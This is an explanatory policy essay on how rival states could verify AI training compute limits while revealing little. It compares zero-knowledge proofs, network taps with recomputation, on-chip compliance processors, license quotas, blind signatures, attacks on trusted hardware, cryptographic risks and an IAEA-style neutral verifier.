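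A developer can avoid most of this work by proving only a random sample of steps. If it misdescribed one step in ten, checking 44 random steps would have a 99 percent chance of catching at least one false description. If the run has a million steps and each proof takes as much compute as 10,000 steps, the 44 proofs add 44 percent to the run's compute. That is still too much, but far less than proving every step, which would take 10,000 times the compute of the run itself.

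*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) describes a method that also samples within each step, which further reduces the computation needed. For the claim about 10^27 FLOP, the method would work as follows.

Before the run, the developer publishes the limit and commitments to its training plan, its dataset and the model's starting weights. The authorizer picks some training examples at random. The developer performs one training step on them and proves that the step followed the plan. This shows that the plan describes something the developer's chips really do, but it doesn't yet show that the run's total stays within the limit.

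During the run, the chips fingerprint a selection of their intermediate results at every step. Separate devices on the network fingerprint the messages between servers. At any time, the authorizer can pick a step and some of the numbers in it. The developer reloads the weights it stored for that step, repeats the calculation and proves that the numbers match the fingerprints. If at least 1 percent of the numbers are wrong, a check of 4,605 numbers will miss every wrong one only about once in 10^20 attempts. Each proof also adds the step's operations to a running total and shows that the total is still under the limit.

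The network devices are there because fingerprints alone don't prove that the calculation happened. Without an independent record of the traffic, a developer could publish fingerprints of a small imaginary run while its chips trained a much larger model. The authorizer's own tap on the cables would give the best protection. A network card that attests to its own software would be easier to install, but the authorizer would have to trust the card.

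Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the method would add 2 to 10 percent to the cost of training, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run. Most of that would go toward making the chips produce exactly the same result each time. The proofs would cost a fraction of a percent of the training budget.

These estimates are for a system that doesn't exist yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect a proof of concept to take about three years and list 13 unsolved problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that determines how to adjust the weights, for a model with at least a million parameters. If this can't be done, they will have to redesign the method.

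Their design also covers only single-site pretraining of models that use all their parameters on every token. It doesn't yet handle mixture-of-experts models or reinforcement learning, both of which are increasingly important at the frontier.

The authorizer would also learn more than whether the run is permitted. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues make the running total public, so a rival could see the run's size at any time and calculate how fast the chips were working. This seems avoidable, because a zero-knowledge proof can show that the total is below a public limit without revealing it. The number of layers and the approximate size of the model would be harder to hide.

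Many earlier proofs of training reveal more, usually by making the training procedure public, because the authorizer needs it to check the proof, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out. That procedure is often a trade secret. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues avoid the problem by using one public checking program for every model and giving it a secret description of the particular run. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) describes a proof for fine-tuning that reveals only fingerprints, resource budgets and whether the training followed an agreed policy. It can also disclose rough totals, such as the amount of export-controlled data, without identifying individual examples.

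Proving the outputs of finished models is getting faster. Xia and colleagues list a system from the company Attestable that proves the output of a 31-billion-parameter model at 53 tokens a second on one H100. A 2024 system took about 0.39 seconds per token for a 13-billion-parameter model, roughly 20 times as long, although the two used different chips and settings. Training is harder to prove because the developer also has to prove how each step changed the weights.

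A hybrid approach might be ready sooner. Xia and colleagues recommend that developers "commit first, prove later", so that they need computationally demanding proofs only for the steps the authorizer picks. One existing system makes commitments during fine-tuning and later repeats sampled parts of the work in trusted hardware. It adds 11 to 36 percent to training time and stores up to 304 gigabytes for every 2,048 training samples, for a model with 14 billion parameters.

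### Copying the traffic and repeating the calculation

Cankaya proposes a method that requires neither a trusted chipmaker nor new mathematics. It starts with network taps, which copy the data passing through a data center's fiber-optic cables. Each tap hashes the data and sends only the hashes to the authorizer, while the developer keeps the data.

Later, the authorizer picks some hashes at random, and the developer has to produce the matching data. The data goes into a mutually trusted cluster, a small set of computers that both sides have secured and that releases only an agreed result. The cluster repeats the calculation that supposedly produced the data and compares the results. The data never leaves the building, even in encrypted form.

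The cluster would check the claim about 10^27 FLOP by rerunning a random sample of training steps and counting the operations in each. It could then multiply the average count by the number of steps in the developer's records and report only whether the total is under the limit. If the developer had trained a larger model than it declared, the sampled traffic wouldn't match the declared calculation.

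The two states don't need to trust any single chip in the cluster. Cankaya recommends at least three separate groups of computers, one trusted by the host state, one by the authorizer and one by a third party. Each group does the same work, and a result leaves the cluster only if all three outputs match. If the authorizer's computers hid a piece of code in their output, it would differ from the output of the host's computers and be blocked. If the host's computers approved a forbidden run, the output of the authorizer's computers would differ, and the approval would be blocked too.

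A similar safeguard applies to the taps. The developer receives a copy of everything the taps send, recalculates the hashes and confirms that the taps sent nothing else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device of this kind for the cables that connect a data center to the outside world. The device provides a reliable record of the traffic, but the states would still have to analyze it.

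Both sides do have to trust the simple equipment that controls where data can go. A fiber splitter, for instance, is two strands of glass fused together, so it has little room to hide anything. They would also need to monitor the building closely. Cankaya proposes using guards, cameras and sensors to record who enters and what equipment they touch. The authorizer would therefore know exactly where the data center was, and would have to send inspectors there occasionally.

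Cankaya wants the equipment to work with existing AI chips, take weeks or months to install, and cost less than 10 percent as much as the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1 percent. These goals look more realistic for inference than for training. A model serving users may need only a few hundred chips, with modest traffic in and out. In a large training run, thousands of chips constantly exchange enormous amounts of data. The taps would have to surround the whole cluster or sample the fastest links inside it, and engineers are still investigating whether the taps can do either reliably.

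Repeating a calculation exactly is also difficult. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add the numbers, which can vary between attempts. Cankaya found that developers can solve this for inference by recording a few details, such as the type of chip, the exact weights, the software versions and how many requests the chips processed together.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite training tests on eight H100s in which forcing a fixed order slowed runs by 1.6 to 8.2 percent. But large runs often also split individual layers across chips, and existing ways of forcing a fixed order in that setup cut communication speed by 64 to 89 percent. Developers would need new software before they could accept this method for their biggest runs.

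A cheaper option is to limit how much data can pass between groups of chips. MIRI's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* explains that these limits depend only on the amount and speed of the traffic, whereas taps usually collect its contents. The authorizer would learn less, but the limits are better suited to preventing large training runs than to checking the size of a permitted one.

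Cankaya doubts that total FLOP is the right thing to verify, because it is weak evidence of whether a state is developing or using AI in forbidden ways. The states could use the same records to check more specific things, such as whether every model in use is on an approved list. They could also add checks later without changing the equipment. This flexibility helps the authorizer catch new forms of cheating, but a host state would be storing evidence for checks it hadn't yet agreed to.

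Scher and Thiergart also treat a limit on training compute as a substitute for international approval of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is safe. They think such approval might be preferable, but that current understanding of AI safety is too undeveloped to specify how to verify a safety case. A machine can check whether a run stays within a FLOP limit, but no cluster could reliably determine whether a run is dangerous until the states had agreed on what "dangerous" means.

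### A second processor beside each chip

Petrie and colleagues propose new hardware that could verify claims about a chip's work without revealing the details. They would put each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a small compliance processor, which they call a guarantee processor. All data and instructions going to or from the chip would pass through this processor.

For the example claim, each compliance processor would count the operations on its own chip. The processors would exchange these counts in signed, encrypted messages and add them up. They could then certify that the run had used less than 10^27 FLOP without revealing the exact figure. If someone opened an enclosure, it would erase the keys its processor needs to sign statements. The designers could also make the enclosure destroy the chip.

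The states could also have the processors enforce the limit. If both states had to approve any change to the rules, the authorizer could check before a run that the right limit was in place. After that, it would need no further information unless something went wrong. The processors could also require approval from several states for large training runs but not for smaller ones.

A plain digital license can enforce the same limit, but it reveals more. If the authorizer issued each of the 100,000 chips an allowance of 10^22 operations, the chips together could not perform more than 10^27. But the authorizer would have to know how many chips there were, and the developer couldn't transfer unused allowance from a broken chip to a working one. Processors that keep a shared total avoid both problems.

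The states would have to trust the design of the compliance processor and everyone who manufactures it. Petrie and colleagues would let anyone examine the design and have all the parties monitor production. Asking a rival to trust this processor is more realistic than asking it to trust an entire AI chip, because the processor can be much simpler. It would still have to withstand attacks by a state that owned thousands of them and could take them apart in private.

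Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chips could stop working unless they install new firmware regularly, for example every three months. Updates would let the states fix security flaws and change the rules. But whoever signs the updates could also stop all the chips, including those doing work that needs no permission, by refusing to sign.

This method needs new hardware, so it would take the longest to introduce. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and another four years to get them into enough data centers. If the firms started now, the mechanisms would come into widespread use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take even longer, at six to ten years. Nobody has measured how much passing all data through a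 second processor would slow down a large run.

Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure and enforce only simpler rules. A limit on total operations is one of the simplest rules, so it might be among the first such a processor could enforce.

### What researchers are testing in late 2026

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes two test systems. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with recomputation on one rack of Nvidia H200s. The firm also supplied the chip and sensors for Kimpson's power measurements. Lucid Computing, a startup, operates racks of H100 servers on which a government-funded team tries to defeat verification methods. The team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including the failures.

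The second project may be more informative, because a method that works for a cooperative developer could still fail against a government determined to cheat. But neither system is close to the size of a frontier training run. Amodo also says that it needs companies and governments to decide which claims matter most, since some tools can verify only one claim. Its three examples are whether chips are doing only inference, whether they are running a model that has passed certain tests, and whether training follows agreed code and data. None of these is a limit on the size of a run.

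The first of those examples is already demanding. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three ways to show that chips meant for inference aren't secretly training a model. A verifier could account for more than 95 percent of the computing, wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, or use recomputation to limit the room for hidden messages to less than 0.01 percent of the output. Any one of these might be enough, but the paper's author knew of no prototype that could do any of them.

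Baker and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025. They found plausible solutions to every problem they identified, both for features built into AI chips and for devices outside them, but they expected that a determined state could get around these methods until researchers made substantial progress. They regarded taps and other external devices as the best way to adapt existing chips, although the strongest versions would need redesigned hardware next to each chip. The Oxford Martin School's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) also outlines a scheme that combines simple devices in each data center with a mutually verified facility for examining secret data.

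The field is small but growing. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May at which more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how outsiders could get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without full access to them. The topics included protected hardware, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation.

American and Chinese researchers have also begun to compare the options together. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, November 24, 2026) covers oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which it treats as complementary. Zero-knowledge proofs fit most naturally into the proof-based approach, and network taps and compliance processors into the infrastructure-based one. Oversight presumably depends more on people, such as inspectors and auditors. Shih and colleagues say the mechanisms vary in maturity and that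 the two countries still need more research and testing to find practical arrangements both would accept.

The most readily available methods rely on people. Baker and colleagues include whistleblower programs and staff interviews, which need little new technology. But these methods are poorly suited to revealing only whether a run is permitted. An engineer questioned by a rival's inspectors about the size of a run also knows how the model works, and is less able than a machine to disclose only that fact.

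Two states that wanted to start soon could begin with taps and a mutually trusted cluster, since these work with existing chips, and add cryptographic proofs or compliance processors when they become practical. Cankaya suggests something like this, with the cluster as the first choice and zero-knowledge proofs as a replacement if they mature. This order would require the most intrusive access to buildings in the early years, when the two sides trusted each other least.

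The table compares how well the finished versions might hide the four kinds of information a rival would want. All of them hide the workload fairly well. They are worse at hiding when and where it runs, because the authorizer has to receive evidence at some point and may need to inspect the equipment.

| Information | Attestation from protected chips | Zero-knowledge proof | Taps and recomputation | Compliance processors |
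|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Hides the exact FLOP, but may reveal the number of chips | Can hide the exact FLOP, but probably not the model's approximate size | Hides the exact FLOP, but the number of hashes indicates how much traffic there was | Hides the exact FLOP and could hide the number of chips in a run |
| Timing | Reveals the start if the authorizer checks the chips first | Reveals the pace of training if the developer publishes fingerprints as it goes | Reveals busy periods unless the taps delay or combine their hashes | Hides dates under a standing limit, but not if each run needs approval |
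| Site | Can hide the address, unless inspectors have to check for tampering | Reveals the address if the authorizer installs its own taps | Reveals the address and requires access to the building | Can hide the exact address, unless inspectors have to check the enclosures |
| Workload | Hides code, data and weights | Hides code, data and weights, but may reveal the number of layers | Hides code, data and weights, but optional labels reveal the type of work | Hides code, data and weights, and reveals only whether the run follows the rules |

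## What would still leak, and could permission be designed to ask for less?

An authorizer that receives only a yes or a no can still record when and how often the host state asked for permission, and how it responded to a refusal. The authorizer's engineers may also have helped build the device that gives the answer, and could have hidden a flaw in it. Better-designed permits could prevent some of these leaks, but most of the remedies reduce the authorizer's control.

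### Permits that don't announce a run

If the host state requests permission just before a training run, the rival learns that one is about to start. The host can avoid this by requesting a quantity of computing instead, because the offline licenses that O'Gara and colleagues describe don't have to name a run. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes using such licenses as a "pause button" that would let governments or international bodies halt large-scale AI development.

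At 40 percent utilization, 100,000 chips with a peak of 10^15 operations a second can perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. A developer with a quota of that size could complete four runs of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, or one run of 10^27 FLOP and many experiments. The authorizer would know only the total. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes a firmware design in which a chip could store several licenses and load the next when one ran out, so the developer wouldn't have to contact anyone when a run began.

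A yearly quota would leave the authorizer unable to stop anything for a year. With quarterly quotas, the same chips could complete a run of 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP before the authorizer could refuse, and with weekly quotas only 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Shorter periods needn't reveal more, as long as every batch of licenses is identical. If the host state collects the full allowance for every chip each Monday, whether or not the chips have work to do, the authorizer learns nothing from the request.

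Unused licenses would have to expire. Otherwise, a developer with half of its yearly allowance left could keep training for six months after the authorizer stopped signing new ones. Each chip would therefore need a trustworthy clock, which is harder to provide on a machine with no network connection.

Quotas still show roughly how many chips the host state has and when new ones arrive, though a chip registry would reveal that anyway. A bigger drawback is that a counter inside one chip can't distinguish a single run of 10^27 FLOP from ten separate runs of 10^26. States that wanted to limit individual runs would also need compliance processors or recomputation.

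If the authorizer insisted on approving each run, the host state could file requests at fixed intervals, for example by submitting an encrypted file of the same length on the first of every month. Most of the files would be empty. A cluster that both sides trust would have to open them, because an official on the authorizer's side would see which were empty. The cluster would also have to keep each decision from the authorizer.

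Under this method, a developer ready on a random day would wait 15 days on average, about half as long as 100,000 chips need for a run of 10^26 FLOP. Weekly filing would cut the average wait to three and a half days, which most developers could probably plan around.

### Signing a license without seeing the site

Each digital license includes the number of the chip it unlocks, so a rival with a list of chips could tell which sites were about to become active. A blind signature would prevent this. The cryptographer David Chaum invented the technique in the early 1980s for digital money, so that a bank could issue a coin without being able to trace who later spent it. In a paper version, the host state would seal the license in an envelope lined with carbon paper. The authorizer would sign the outside, and the carbon would copy the signature onto the license without the authorizer seeing the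 chip number.

The original version uses RSA, a common signature method. The authorizer publishes two numbers, n and e, and keeps a third, d, secret. It signs a message m by calculating m^d and keeping the remainder after division by n. To hide m, the host state picks a random number r and sends m × r^e instead:

(m × r^e)^d = m^d × r

Dividing the result by r leaves m^d, a valid signature on a message the authorizer never saw. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, but small numbers can show the steps. Let n = 33, e = 3 and d = 7, and suppose the license is the number 5. The host state picks r = 2 and calculates 5 × 2^3 = 40, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 33. The authorizer receives the 7, raises it to the seventh power and returns the remainder, 28. The host state halves this to get 14. The chip cubes 14, finds a remainder of 5 and accepts the license. The authorizer can't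 work backward from 7 to the license, because almost any license could have produced it.

Nobody appears to have proposed blind signatures for AI chips, though they would combine well with quotas. Since the authorizer can't read what it signs, the host state might get it to sign a license for ten times the agreed amount. Digital money avoids this problem by using a different key for each denomination. A chip could likewise treat any signature from a particular key as permission for exactly one week of work. The authorizer could then count its signatures to find the total it had permitted.

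Missing chips would be harder to deal with. Aarne and Petrie worry that a state could let some of its chips disappear and plausibly blame theft or accident. If the authorizer could refuse to license those chips, it wouldn't have to decide whether to believe the story. But with blind signatures, it might license them without knowing. The host state could attach a zero-knowledge proof that a chip wasn't on the list of missing ones, but both sides would then have to trust a much more complicated system. Rivals already know where most large data centers are, so blind signatures would mainly hide which of them were active.

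### Limiting the number of questions

A series of well-chosen yes-or-no questions can reveal almost any number, even though a single yes reveals little. Suppose the authorizer knows that a run is below 10^27 FLOP. It asks whether the run is below 5 × 10^26, then keeps asking about the midpoint of the remaining range. For a run of 3.1 × 10^26, the first four answers are yes, no, yes and yes, which place it between 2.5 and 3.125 × 10^26. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow it to 1/1,024 of its original width, which is far more precise than an estimate from the number of chips and the dates.

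An answer reveals this much only if it could easily have gone either way. If p is the probability that the authorizer gave to a yes beforehand, the average information in the answer, measured in bits, is:

information = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

The answer provides one bit when p is 0.5, but only 0.08 bits when p is 0.99. A host state could therefore confirm that 12 routine runs, each with p at 0.99, were under the agreed limit and reveal about as much as it would by answering one question about a single run with p at 0.5.

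The best protection is to write the question into the agreement, so that the authorizer can't choose its own thresholds. Aarne and Petrie expect states to renegotiate thresholds as AI changes. Each new threshold is in effect a new question, but one a year would reveal little. The states could also allow a few extra questions, perhaps three a year, and program the mutually trusted cluster to reject any others.

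That limit would have to cover every question about the same computing, because a rival can learn from the difference between two answers. The rival might ask whether all of the host state's sites together had performed more than 10^27 operations, and then ask again, leaving out one site. If the answer changed from yes to no, the rival would know that the omitted site had done a significant part of the work. Statistical agencies sometimes add random errors to their figures to protect individuals, but an authorizer could hardly accept such errors in answers about forbidden runs.

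The host state also needs to know what the rival is asking. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests limiting a regulator's power by letting data flow only for voluntary verification, without remote monitoring or control. Aarne and Petrie similarly argue that the user of a compliance processor would always know what was being verified and could refuse an illegal demand.

But refusing one question after answering several similar ones would reveal something, so the host state would do better to refuse every question that wasn't on the agreed list, even when an honest answer would help it.

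### Automatic rules instead of case-by-case decisions

When an official refuses a run, the developer has to justify it to get the decision reversed. The appeal might reveal what the model is for, how the developer trains it and why a smaller run wouldn't do. An authorizer could refuse a harmless run to see which parts of the plan the developer changes and which it defends. If the chips apply a fixed rule themselves, the developer has nobody to persuade, and the rival may never learn that the developer tried to start a forbidden run.

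Aarne and Petrie compare agreements based on verification, on automatic rules (which they call rulesets), and on an authority's discretion. The table summarizes their comparison and adds an estimate of what the authorizer would need to know.

| Basis of the agreement | What happens to a forbidden run | What the authorizer needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | It can start, but other states retaliate if the host state can't show that it complied | Whether completed work followed the rules | Nobody can block a run in advance |
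| Automatic rules | The chips won't carry it out | Little about individual runs, but inspectors have to check the chips for tampering | The rules can miss dangerous work |
| Discretion | An authority withholds the license | Whatever the authority considers relevant | The authority can abuse its power |

Automatic rules require the least disclosure. Aarne and Petrie think that with a mature system, states might let most AI computing go largely untracked and uninspected. All the main states would have to sign regular updates to the rules. If they couldn't agree on a new update, a majority could extend the old one, so no single state could make the rules lapse by refusing to sign.

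This safeguard doesn't work for two states, because a majority would require both. The United States and China would need to include other countries, or agree that old rules remain in force until both sign new ones. But then a state that benefited from an outdated rule could keep it indefinitely. Aarne and Petrie also suggest that chips could always permit small clusters and previously approved uses, such as running a model known to be safe. This would limit the damage a rival could do by refusing to sign.

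If the rules are automatic, the authorizer can't respond to dangers the negotiators didn't foresee. Aarne and Petrie point out that harm often depends on what people do with the results of a computation. A chip could not easily detect that it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. An official would probably ask why a military laboratory was planning its first large biological model, but a chip would check the run's size and let it start. Developers could also design their runs to stay just inside the rules.

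The authorizer would lose bargaining power too. Aarne and Petrie see a mutual veto mainly as leverage that a lagging state could use to make the leader slow down or share technology, and they don't expect states to use the veto regularly. The simplest veto would disable much of the other side's AI computing and require little information about individual runs. A veto on only the runs that advance the state of the art would do less damage, but the authorizer would have to know which runs those were.

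Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which the rules ban the most dangerous kinds of training, and developers of other powerful models share verified results from safety and capability tests. Rivals would be safer sharing only whether a model had passed.

They also think that verification alone would probably be more stable than automatic rules. If one side cheated, the other could abandon the agreement at once, whereas chips with built-in rules would keep restricting the honest side until it found a way around them. This is a strong argument against giving a rival any control over the start of a run, but it is weaker if a single forbidden run could do irreversible harm before anyone responded.

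### Checking devices that might spy or give false answers

As with the devices that check nuclear warheads, the host state fears leaks and the authorizer fears false reports. Fixing one problem can worsen the other. For example, a sealed case makes it harder for the host state to tamper with a device, but also to see what the device is doing.

Aarne and Petrie consider commercial security hardware a poor starting point because chipmakers hurry their products to market and most buyers can't judge their security. Published designs are easier to examine, but experts can still miss a deliberate flaw. People have long suspected the US National Security Agency of weakening two American encryption standards, and flaws in a physical enclosure could be even harder to spot than flaws in cryptography. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that engineers from both sides design the most sensitive parts together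 and justify every choice, so that one with a hidden purpose would stand out.

If the two sides couldn't work together, each could build its own processor to the same specification. The device would lock if the two processors' outputs differed, a safeguard similar to the one in a mutually trusted cluster. Each side could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to break into. Aarne and Petrie wouldn't have each side build the other's processor, because the maker could exploit a hidden flaw in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other side's chips.

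The states would also have to check that the factory followed the design. Aarne and Petrie would test a small random sample of finished devices thoroughly, perhaps one in a thousand. The chance of catching an attack is then:

chance = 1 − 0.999^(number of altered devices)

The chance that sampling finds at least one altered device is 0.1 percent if there is only one, 63 percent if there are 1,000, and over 99 percent if there are 5,000. Sampling therefore protects the authorizer much better than the host state, because hiding a large run would require thousands of altered devices, while a single one may be enough to steal a model. Aarne and Petrie would also distribute finished devices at random, which would make it harder for a rival to get an altered one into a particular developer's data center.

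A device that can't send data out protects the host state better, whatever flaws it contains. Engineers could leave out any radio, shield the case and use a one-way optical link, with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so that data could enter but not leave. The device's answer still has to come out, and the timing of even a single yes can carry a hidden message. If the device could reply at any second of the day, it would have 86,400 options, enough to convey about 16 bits, so it should reply at a fixed time.

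Trusted execution environments have a worse record. In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech disclosed the TEE.fail attack. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory and extracted secret keys, including those that sign attestations. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) forged attestation reports on Intel hardware with a small, cheap device that someone could install in minutes.

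Other attacks don't require anyone to touch the hardware. *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD processors that can read and alter protected data or forge attestations. *SKYFALL* also recovers protected data from AMD processors. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden found that an attacker can redirect a connection to a compromised machine after the user has checked a genuine one. None of the seven countermeasures they tested prevented this, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026).

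These attacks target ordinary server processors, but they also matter for AI chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) explains that in Nvidia's system, the protected part of the server's main processor holds the code and data before they reach the AI chip and controls how the chip is set up.

| What an attacker can do | Danger for the host state | Danger for the authorizer |
|---|---|---|
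| Read protected data | The rival obtains weights or code from a machine it can reach | The host state reads a secret safety test and trains its model to pass |
| Forge an attestation | A saboteur makes a permitted run look forbidden | A forbidden run looks permitted |
| Redirect a connection | Secret data goes to a machine the rival controls | Reports come from a machine other than the one it checked |

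Trusted execution environments mainly protect cloud customers from the company that owns the machines. In an authorization agreement, the host state would usually control both the machines and the secrets, so leaks would threaten it mostly where the rival also had access, such as in a shared cluster. False reports are the more serious problem, because the host state would have the machines and plenty of time and privacy to tamper with them.

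Chipmakers don't claim to stop an attacker in that position. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced that the company planned no fix, because its product isn't meant to resist physical attacks. Nvidia's protection for AI chips also doesn't cover sophisticated physical attacks.

An authorizer therefore shouldn't rely only on attestations from today's commercial chips. It would also need cameras, seals or separate equipment that repeats some of the work. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that hardware only needs to show evidence of tampering, since tamper-proof hardware is unrealistic. That standard would satisfy an authorizer that could respond to a broken seal. It would help the host state less, because discovering a broken seal doesn't recover information that has already leaked.

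### What if the cryptography fails?

Signatures and proofs depend on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. Allen and colleagues describe the certificates that trusted computers produce as almost impossible to forge if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. Some such assumptions have proved less reliable than experts expected.

On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and haven't named the affected methods or published how they found the weaknesses.

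The findings don't affect the US government's standards for post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics to resist attacks by future quantum computers. Both companies plan to move their systems to those standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

The NSA had already urged operators of national security systems on December 2 to switch to post-quantum encryption faster, Otto (2026) reported in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. New purchases for these systems must use post-quantum methods from January 1, and federal agencies have until 2030 to switch, five years less than before. Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and four other companies backed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

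If a weakness let the host state forge signatures, it could start its chips without permission or send false reports. If the weakness broke encryption, a rival could read new messages and any old ones it had stored. One state might also learn of the weakness before the other. Anthropic and OpenAI reported their findings to the US government and restricted access to the details. If China had been using one of the affected methods to control American training runs, Washington might have known about the weakness long before Beijing did. A discovery by a Chinese laboratory could put the United States in the same position.

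Replacing the cryptography in a chip can be difficult. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with thousands of small license checkers spread across each chip. Each checker has a permanent copy of the public key and circuits for one elliptic-curve signature method, which isn't post-quantum. If someone broke that method, the owner would have to replace the chip. The NSA's advisory mentions equipment that can't receive updates, and two states would be unwise to install millions more such devices.

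Moving to the new standards doesn't remove the risk. In November, Anthropic shared separate findings about lattices, the mathematical structures behind two of those standards. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) found that the new attack needs a large quantum computer and vastly more computation than earlier attacks, which are already far beyond practical reach. It recommends continuing the transition, but also combining methods based on different mathematics and designing systems so that users can replace a method quickly.

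A chip could follow this advice by requiring two signatures based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both methods. It could also hold a third method in reserve. The states should agree in advance that either can order a switch to the reserve method without the other's consent. If both had to sign the switch, a state that knew how to exploit the old method could delay it.

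Blind signatures would also need new mathematics, because a large quantum computer could break the RSA version and the new American standards for quantum-resistant signatures don't include a blind scheme.

No commitment used in a zero-knowledge proof can guarantee both secrecy and protection against later changes if the opponent has unlimited computing power. If a commitment hides its contents perfectly, many different contents must fit it, so a developer with enough computing power could swap one for another.

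Two rivals should probably choose perfect secrecy and accept the risk that someone discovers how to switch the contents. If that happens, the states can use a better method for the next run, but the host state can't take back a leaked secret.

### A neutral body that passes on only the verdict

The states could also let a third party read the full request and tell the rival only whether the run was permitted. The third party's experts could notice a suspicious purpose or an unfamiliar method, which a chip could not do. They could also hear an appeal without passing the developer's explanation on to the rival.

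The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is the closest precedent. Its standard agreement requires it to collect only the information it needs and to protect commercial secrets. If a state considers a design especially sensitive, the agency can study it on the state's premises without taking a copy. States can also reject individual inspectors. In the early 1980s, countries with uranium centrifuges negotiated limited, short-notice visits to the rooms that held them, so that inspectors could check for illicit enrichment without studying the machines at length.

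The IAEA seems to have protected technical secrets better than politically important ones. There is no well-known case of an inspector giving one country's centrifuge design to another. A. Q. Khan, who took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the 1970s, had worked for a Dutch contractor, not the IAEA. But the agency's confidential reports on Iran often reach journalists within hours. In 2012, hackers published nuclear experts' contact details stolen from an old IAEA server. Iran has accused the agency of exposing Iranian scientists, some of whom were later assassinated, but it hasn't publicly proved that the information came from the IAEA.

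A neutral AI body might therefore keep a training method secret but fail to hide that a developer was planning an unusually large run. Training methods would also be harder to protect than centrifuge designs, because an AI expert who remembers a better method could use it at their next employer, while an inspector who remembers a centrifuge design would still need a factory to build one. Many of the people qualified to judge a frontier run have worked for American or Chinese developers, or may want to later.

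The two states could require the experts to work only on computers at a secure site, show each of them only part of the request, and bar them from working for AI developers for several years afterwards. Reading sensitive designs on the owner's premises, as the IAEA does, would also help because the body would have no central archive for spies to steal. To prevent the kind of infiltration that ruined the inspections in Iraq, both states would need to approve the staff. But if either could reject any expert it distrusted, they might struggle to find enough people who understood frontier training.
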